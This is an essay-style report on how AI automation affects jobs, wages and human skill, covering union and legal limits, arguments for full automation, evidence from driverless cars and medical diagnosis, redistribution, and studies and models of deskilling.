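Union contracts let workers trade limits on automation against other things they want. The International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, closed US ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. In February 2025, its members approved a six-year contract that raises wages by about 62% and bans fully automated equipment. Employers can still introduce partly automated cranes, as long as they provide jobs for union members alongside them.

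The strike shows what Brynjolfsson means by bargaining power. The dockworkers could in effect shut down the ports, and employers gave them a say over machines that might have taken that power away. Few workers are in such a strong position. An importer in New York can't easily do without a harbour, whereas a company can move a call centre abroad or replace it with software.

Governments can also reserve work for people. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The law's stated purpose is to protect patients, so its justification goes beyond saving jobs but depends on the evidence. If trials showed that AI therapy was safer and more effective for some patients, the law would be denying them better care.

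### A slower pace

Some economists would let automation go ahead, but more slowly. In Beraja and Zorzi's model in *Inefficient Automation*, workers who lose their jobs need time to find new ones and can borrow only a little in the meantime, so they have to cut their spending sharply just when they are poorest. Companies ignore this hardship and therefore automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that cares about efficiency but not equality.

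A government could slow automation with a tax that it later removes. In a working paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimate that this would raise welfare by 4%, and find that slowing automation remains worthwhile even if the government also offers generous social insurance. The result depends on workers eventually having other jobs to move into. If AI takes those jobs as well, a slower pace only postpones the loss, though it might give older workers time to reach retirement.

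### Jobs lost by late 2026

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. But the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. CBS News reported in October 2026 that economists had not yet seen major displacement and that most AI-related layoffs were in the technology industry.

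Counts of layoffs caused by AI rely on the reasons companies give. These counts could be too high, since a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI because it sounds more modern than admitting a mistake. They also miss jobs that companies never advertise because AI does the work, which would make them too low. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. That would produce more complete figures, but companies would still have to decide which layoffs AI had caused.

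Call centres should show the effect early because chatbots do much of the same work. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The fall coincided with the spread of AI chatbots and began in rich countries, which fits the theory that AI is responsible but doesn't rule out other causes, such as weaker demand or customers moving to websites. In the Philippines, however, the industry's association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

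*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% compared with less exposed work, even after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. This is what one would expect if AI replaces textbook knowledge before experience. But technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and the study can't fully separate these causes from the effect of AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours up to 2024.

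If companies are hiring fewer beginners, the damage to skills may come later than the damage to jobs. Rohde argues that managers who see AI's output can believe they have replaced an ability when they have replaced only some of the work that ability produced. A firm can stop training juniors for several years without noticing the loss of skill, because its senior staff can still correct the AI's mistakes.

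In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, nearly 80% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to protect workers, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, compared with 8% who said too slowly. These answers are not evidence that AI has eliminated many jobs, and they don't show whether people would accept higher prices to keep someone else employed.

### Who pays for the limits?

Critics object that limits on automation protect people who already have jobs at the expense of everyone else. Suppose a rule keeps 100 workers in jobs that pay 60,000 a year, when machines could do each job for 20,000. Customers pay an extra 4 million a year, or 40,000 per job. Some customers are poorer than the workers they support, and some wanted one of the protected jobs but could not get it. The public also goes without the better or safer services that automation might have brought.

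Compensating workers for automation could be cheaper than limiting it. Employers and dockworkers on the US West Coast agreed on such compensation in 1960. The employers gained the freedom to mechanise, and in return paid about $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

Supporters of limits reply that compensation on this scale is rare, and that the dockworkers got it because they could still refuse the machines. Workers who accept the machines first and negotiate afterwards may get nothing, as Brynjolfsson thinks happened with free trade. On this view, a limit can be valuable even if workers eventually give it up, because they can trade it for compensation.

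The cost of a limit also depends on the machine. If the machine costs 58,000 a year instead of 20,000, keeping each worker costs customers only 2,000 a year. Limits are therefore cheapest for so-so automation, where workers would lose a lot and customers would gain little. They are hardest to defend where a machine is much cheaper than the workers it replaces or saves lives.

Some expensive jobs may still be worth keeping as a fallback. If 100 crane operators could keep a port open while a cyberattack disabled its automated cranes, employing them might be worth the extra 4 million a year, as long as they operated cranes often enough to stay in practice.

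## The case for automating as much work as possible

Protecting jobs from automation causes harms that layoff counts don't include, such as illnesses that faster research might have cured and years people spend on work they dislike. People who want machines to do as much work as possible think these harms far outweigh the benefits of protecting jobs. The hope that machines could free people from work is much older than AI. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that people might need to work only fifteen hours a week within a hundred years.

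### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) at the start of the Great Depression, when many people thought economic progress was over. He blamed part of the trouble on "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected this to pass, and predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years.

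Keynes accepted that people might never satisfy their desire to be better off than their neighbours. But he thought they would eventually have enough of everything else and prefer to spend their energy on things other than making money. They could then share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Income per head in Britain and the United States is more than four times its 1930 level, yet most full-time employees still work well over 30 hours a week. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky, in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. A country can therefore become as rich as Keynes expected without most people getting the free time he predicted.

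### Mechanize: full automation is coming anyway

Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize in 2025 to help automate the whole economy. The company makes simulated workplaces and tests for training AI to do people's jobs, according to the launch statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*. The founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Fortune reported that the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor.

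In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that societies cannot choose AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. Their example is cleaning a room. A better vacuum cleaner still needs someone to push it, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners. If a robot can do the whole job, a company can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. They predict that companies that refuse to use such robots will struggle and countries that refuse will fall behind.

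They also argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Ten years later, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish both developed irrigation, cotton weaving and professional armies without any contact.

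The founders consider two apparent exceptions. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but other fuels worked about as well, whereas many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. Human cloning is a better exception, but it would take decades or even centuries to give a country an advantage. AI would give one quickly, so they believe governments can delay it but not forgo it.

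Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor is essential, but weaker evidence that people must use or own an invention in a particular way. For example, telephones spread almost everywhere, but some countries ran them as a public service and others left them to private companies.

The founders admit that governments can delay automation. If it will come anyway, Mechanize can only bring it forward, and the case for doing so depends on what people gain by having it sooner and lose by having less time to prepare. The founders expect large gains, including cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. They also have a commercial interest, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Mowshowitz thinks founding the company made sense given their beliefs, but he thinks those beliefs are wrong. In particular, he rejects their claims that AI able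 to do everything people can is still relatively far off and that speeding up its development won't make its problems harder.

### Bastani: luxury for everyone

The British writer Aaron Bastani argues for a similar goal from the left in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expects automation, solar power, gene editing, asteroid mining and food grown without animals to make most necessities extremely cheap. He argues that under capitalism, companies will protect their profits by keeping these things artificially scarce, as they already do with copyright. He wants the public to own more of the economy and everyone to have free housing, transport, education, healthcare and access to information. He uses "communism" to mean a society in which nobody has to work for a living and luxury is no longer only for the rich.

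In his book *Postcapitalism*, the journalist Paul Mason proposed using automation to expand free time and activity outside the market. He warns that long before any machine can out-think people, the owners of digital technology will have more power over society than any monopolist or dictator of the past 200 years.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, agrees that patents can keep people from getting life-saving treatments that cost almost nothing to make. But he doubts that scarcity will end. Computers and robots may become cheaper while housing, energy and food become relatively more expensive, because nobody can make more land. Free housing would then be one of Bastani's most expensive promises.

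### What happens to output and wages

The economic case for full automation depends on removing the last jobs that only people can do. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, and one unit of output takes ten tasks, each an hour's work for a person or a machine. Without machines, the workers make 100 units an hour. The table shows the effect of adding machines. Its last column shows how much output one more worker would add, which is roughly what competing employers would pay.

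| Tasks only people can do | Machines | Output per hour | Gain from one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 4,500 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 1 of 10 | 4,500 | 550 | 0.1 |
| 1 of 10 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| None | 99,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

When machines become able to do four more tasks, output rises from 200 to 550 but the wage halves. There are too few machines to do all the work in the nine tasks they can now do, so many people still do those tasks and are worth no more to an employer than a machine. Once companies have built enough machines, people are needed only for the tenth task, and the wage rises to 1. But output then can't go above 1,000, even with a million machines, because 1,000 people can do the tenth task only 1,000 times an hour.

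If machines learn the tenth task too, output grows with the number of machines. A worker is again worth only as much as a machine, so the wage falls back to 0.1.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a more flexible model, in which extra work on one task can partly make up for less on another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. They simulate four scenarios:

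| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

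Output grows by about 2% a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18% in the two AGI scenarios. At 2% an economy takes 35 years to double, and at 18% only about four. The higher figure comes from the formula

growth = (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18.

Each unit of machinery produces 0.5 units of output a year and loses 0.1 units to wear. Subtracting 0.04 accounts for people's preference for having things sooner, and dividing by 2 accounts for their reluctance to live frugally now so that they can be much richer later. These values are illustrative, so the 18% is not a forecast.

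Scarce resources would make the results worse for workers. If 10% of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage over machines in some tasks, so they can gain by trading with them. Korinek accepts this but notes that the same was true of horses, which lost most of their economic value once engines became common.

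A society could keep wages high by reserving some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing, but slowing automation would cost a growing share of output. In the first table, reserving the tenth task would keep the wage at 1 instead of 0.1, but reduce output from 10,000 units to 1,000. If people shared the 10,000 units equally, each would have 10. Supporters of full automation therefore see reserved jobs as an expensive way to help workers, but their argument depends on people sharing the output.

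### What delay costs road users and patients

Driverless taxis are the best evidence so far that holding back automation can lead to injuries. Waymo, which runs them in five American urban areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had been in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the figure of about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

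Waymo based its figures for human drivers on police records from the areas where it operates, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. All of its figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Many human crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrected for this in its figures for crashes causing any injury, but not in those for crashes causing serious injuries.

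The company produced these results itself, though it publishes the data for others to check, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The average human driver is also an easier standard to beat than a sober, attentive one. None of the cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that have already been mapped. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, because at the US average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected if humans had driven this distance.

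Suppose people in one city drive a billion miles a year on similar streets. They would have about 210 crashes with a serious or fatal injury at the human rate, and about 11 at Waymo's rate. Delaying a complete switch to driverless cars by a year would then mean about 200 more of these crashes. The benefit of switching would be smaller if cheap driverless taxis drew people away from buses and trains, putting more cars on the road.

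The evidence from medicine is impressive but less direct. Microsoft published a study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. The study follows a method from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. A separate language model answers from the case file.

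Microsoft's medical AI, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for physicians who could use reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the AI scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests it ordered would also have cost a third to a half as much, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

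Much of this advantage came from the underlying language models. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases with only a short prompt. MAI-DxO, which has several AI agents discuss each case, raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to about $5,400.

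The physicians worked alone, whereas hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that when a file didn't answer a question, the language model could supply a result nobody had measured in the patient. The emergency cases included only hospitalized patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency files corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. The study didn't measure whether patients recovered. Microsoft plans to test the system on consenting patients at a Boston hospital, alongside their normal care.

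A hospital could adopt such a system without replacing its doctors. Keeping them involved in diagnosis helps only if they catch the AI's mistakes more often than they overrule it when it is right. Korinek expects many professionals to become a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's advice while knowing that their own judgement would often make it worse.

### Who receives the income?

Mechanize's founders accept that full automation could push wages below what people need to survive. Matthew Barnett had argued in a post for Epoch AI that lower wages need not make people poor, because they could live on dividends, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue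 rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year.

The example with ten tasks shows how little redistribution this might take. After full automation, 1,000 workers earn 0.1 each, or 100 in total, and the machines' owners receive the other 9,900. A 10% tax on the owners would raise 990. Dividing that equally among the workers would raise each one's income to 1.09, slightly more than the wage of 1 they earned when the tenth task still needed people. Korinek similarly thinks a small share of the extra output could compensate everyone who lost wages, though he expects political difficulties.

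Without that tax, people who own nothing would have a tenth of their old wage. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of national income in developed countries. In the example they receive 99%, so differences in wealth become differences in income. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely unless governments redistribute heavily. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income goes to the owners of capital.

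Wages may not disappear entirely. Trammell points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that some goods need people by definition, such as a concert whose audience wants to hear human musicians. Korinek adds sport, religious services and perhaps therapy. If rich owners spent much of their income on such things, workers would receive more of that income, but displaced workers such as truck drivers couldn't easily move into jobs such as concert pianist.

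Mechanize's founders offer their reassurance only to citizens of rich democracies. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an AI system whose owners pay taxes in California. She couldn't vote for a share of that tax revenue, and her government might have few AI companies to tax. The comparison with Qatar has the same weakness, because migrants do most of the work there but can't claim most of the benefits.

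### Would the payments last?

Governments that no longer need people's work might stop paying them. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries have spent more on welfare as they have grown richer. In developed countries, public social spending has risen over the past century from less than 10% of national output to between 15% and 35%. They also argue that the rich have only modest political influence, because otherwise the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago.

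Throughout that century, however, people could still strike or rebel. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* describes a pessimistic view in which people won many of their rights that way, and in which autonomous weapons could weaken the threat of revolt too. The growth of welfare fits both this view and Mechanize's, so it can't show which is right.

Pensioners are better evidence for Mechanize's argument. They keep their benefits even though employers no longer need them, partly because they vote. But most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have their own reasons to support pensions. The owners of AI systems, by contrast, would not expect to become poor.

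Oil states are a closer comparison because they need their taxpayers less. Qatar pays its citizens generously. Equatorial Guinea also became rich from oil, but much of its population stayed poor while the ruling family lived in luxury. A government that can afford to redistribute wealth may still not do it.

Bastani would rely less on taxing private owners and more on public ownership. That would remove one powerful group that could oppose redistribution, but citizens would still need a way to control the government that ran the machines.

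### What would people do with their time?

Keynes looked forward to abundance but dreaded the adjustment, because people had spent generations learning to strive and not to enjoy themselves. He thought most wealthy people of his day had failed to find a good use for their freedom, but this was his impression of a small class, and he expected ordinary people to do better with practice. He also thought everyone would want some work for a long time to come, and that three hours a day would be enough.

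Barnett and colleagues compare the end of work to the end of child labour. Poor farming families needed their children to work, but as machines made them richer, children could go to school and play instead. Barnett and colleagues expect adults freed from work to study, socialise, play and travel. However, adults and schools gave children's days a new structure, and nobody has planned anything comparable for adults.

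The economist Tyler Cowen also expects more leisure, and thinks people will have so much meaning in their lives that the problem will be exhaustion. He says AI has made him work harder so far. The experiment with work and cash in Bangladeshi refugee camps suggests that income alone may not be enough. Supporters of automation can reply that people could still choose to work, but voluntary work might not make them feel as needed.

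### Can a fully automated society keep a fallback?

Neither of the two Mechanize essays discusses how people would cope if the machines stopped. In the example, 1,000 people with no machines make 100 units, 1% of what the fully automated economy produces, and only if they still have the skills and tools of the old economy. The cost of stopping every machine, C in the switch-off threshold, would therefore be close to the economy's whole output for as long as the machines stayed off.

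A rich society could afford to prepare. Paying 20 of the 1,000 people the average income of 10 to train full time would cost 200, or 2% of output. They couldn't supply everyone by hand, but they might keep simple pumps, power stations and food stores running. The society could also keep a second set of machines with different software, so people could stop one set without losing everything. Mechanize's goal doesn't rule out either precaution, but competition pushes companies to drop both.

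Practice may also bring back some of the harm that automation removed. Suppose the city that drives a billion miles a year switches to driverless cars but has people drive 5% of the miles, to keep competent drivers in case the software fails. At the rates Waymo reports, the city would have about 21 serious crashes a year instead of 11. Simulators and closed tracks could reduce that number, but drivers would get less experience in real traffic. Whether the practice is worth ten more serious crashes a year depends on how likely the cars are to stop all at once, and how many people would then need a driver.

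## Whether people keep skills that machines exercise for them

Bainbridge feared that operators would lose skills they no longer practised. Researchers have since looked for this loss among doctors, students, programmers, pilots, drivers and accountants. Someone who does badly without a machine may have forgotten how to do the task, may never have learned it, or may still have the skill but pay less attention. Attention might return within days, but a skill the person never learned could take years to build.

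### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was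 25.3%, which was also lower than before the clinics had it, though that difference could be due to chance.

The 19 doctors were not beginners. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme during the study, on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did 74% more examinations in the second period. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. The detection rate also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, which often happens by chance because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, a more serious kind, found per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's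 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Lack of practice is not a convincing explanation either. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI, which would mean that their attention had declined more than their skill.

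Two later studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
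|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they don't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and one of them did only 14 examinations in the last phase.

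Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI between days when they had it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital that gave up AI permanently might recover quickly, but its doctors would be at their least attentive during an unexpected one-day outage.

A Japanese study casts doubt on that explanation, because its doctors also had AI for only some of their examinations, yet their adenoma detection without AI did not decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues compared 4,712 examinations over three years at a Yokohama hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. The study covered 53 doctors and did not assign patients at random,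 according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Ordinary learning over the three years could also have offset some deskilling.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That is weak evidence that AI is already making doctors worse.

Patients may also gain from AI even if their doctors lose some skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others. The study did not test the doctors with the AI off. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until someone removes the AI.

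### Students and programmers who learn with AI

Evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their books and notes, an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a version of the chatbot designed as a tutor. They gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer.

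| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice sessions than those with books, but 17% lower in the exam. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but neither raised nor lowered exam scores.

An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time when tested with the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" The paper nevertheless attributes most of the harm to students using the chatbot as a crutch, and less to its mistakes. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so people may not notice this kind of loss.

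The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show how long the harm lasts. It also measured how much students learned, not whether they lost skills they already had. A chatbot that made fewer mistakes would be more useful during practice, but students might also copy from it more.

Hints written by AI can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-tutor group.

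Working adults can have the same problem as the students. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The biggest gap was in debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The programmers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

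The programmers who had the AI write the code tended to score badly, while those who asked it to explain ideas tended to do much better. The programmers chose their own approach, though, so the better scores may partly reflect more curiosity or ability. The experiment was also short and used a chat assistant, whereas many programmers now give whole projects to AI agents and may see even less of the code.

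These results matter for fallbacks because if an AI system's code failed, a person would have to debug it. Even a firm that kept hiring juniors could end up without experts if AI did the work the juniors would have learned from.

### Pilots, drivers and accountants

People can keep the skills for one part of a job while losing those for another, as flying shows. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 16 pilots flew with three levels of automation, from autopilot to manual control with only basic instruments.

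The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse at these tasks, which fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who mostly watch.

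Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots years earlier, so they can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, is less reassuring about hand-flying. It reports that airline pilots with less recent practice, such as long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than those with more.

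Satellite navigation takes over a similar mental task for drivers. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most since the first test.

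People with a poor sense of direction may use satellite navigation more. Dahmani and Bohbot checked for this and found that heavy users did not rate their sense of direction as worse to begin with. But people may misjudge their own sense of direction, and 13 drivers are too few to show whether the heavy use or the poor sense of direction came first.

Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a rare case of an organisation giving up its software (*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, 2018; *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, 2023). Accountants at the firm had relied for years on software that handled clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Without it, they found that they no longer fully understood work for which they were still responsible.

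The researchers describe a loop in which reliable software makes people complacent, so they stop checking its results and keeping up their own knowledge, and then rely on it even more. Managers may not notice for years because the work still gets done. The study covers only one firm and relies mainly on interviews, so it shows how this can happen but not how common it is.

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often expect human ability to return by itself once they remove an AI system. There is little evidence on whether it does. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental hiring tool that was biased against women, but no public account shows whether three years with the tool affected its recruiters' judgement.

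### A model of how capability falls

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to explain these different cases with one model. They represent human capability, H, as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (full mastery). D is the share of work that people delegate to a machine. Capability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part describes learning. People learn only from the share of work they still do, 1 − D, where D is the share they delegate. They learn faster if they already know something and more slowly as they approach mastery. The learning rate is α, and ε is a small capacity to relearn from almost nothing. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with D.

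Suppose α and β are both 0.02 a week, ε is 0.01, and a group of workers starts with a capability of 0.8. If they delegate 90% of their work, then each week

learning = 0.02 × 0.81 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0003

forgetting = 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0144,

so capability falls by about 0.014 a week. If they delegate only 20%, it falls by about 0.0006. The last column shows where capability would eventually settle if the workers kept delegating the same share.

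| Share delegated | Weekly change at a capability of 0.8 | Eventual capability |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.0006 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −0.006 | 0.10 |
| 80% | −0.012 | 0.003 |
| 90% | −0.014 | 0.001 |

At 90%, capability would halve in about 40 weeks. If the workers then stopped using the machine completely, they would need about 88 weeks, roughly twice as long, to get back to 0.8.

People also decide how much to delegate, so the model has a second equation:

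dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

K is the AI's capability, γ is how strongly people respond to a gap between that capability and their own, and δ is the pressure to do what others do. If the AI is more capable than people, they delegate more to it. Their own capability then falls, which widens the gap and leads them to delegate still more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their work. Average human capability ended at 0.59 when AI capability was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90, and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. They propose a threshold near 0.85, beyond which a small improvement in AI causes a large loss of human skill. They estimate AI capability by dividing a model's scores on professional and academic tests by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, with a score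 of 0.86.

They also simulated rules that reserve some tasks for people, with AI capability at 0.90.

| Tasks reserved for people | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Reserving 20% leaves people with 92% more capability than having no rule does. Occasional AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise. In a separate simulation, capability was 0.13 if the AI never failed and 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time.

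### Problems with the model

The 92% figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because people who start at 0.8 and end at 0.31 have lost more than 60% of their capability, even with the rule. The paper's results contradict the claim in its introduction that reserving 20% of tasks preserves most human capability. In the weekly example, delegating 80% of tasks leaves people with almost no capability. The simulation shows a smaller loss, partly because it assumes that AI can do only about 70% of tasks and that people learn faster than they forget.

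Park and colleagues also exaggerate how hard it would be to recover. They say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. They calculate that people starting with no capability would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to get halfway to mastery. But solving their equation with their own values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as people improve. Elsewhere, they give a recovery time of 78 steps. The model implies a slow recovery, but it does not show that the loss is permanent.

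The equation may be too pessimistic about individuals, because it assumes that someone who has forgotten a skill learns no faster than someone who never had it. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. Park and colleagues allow for this by testing a larger ε, which cuts the recovery time from 78 steps to 28. An organisation whose experts have all retired can't benefit from their memories, so it would recover more slowly.

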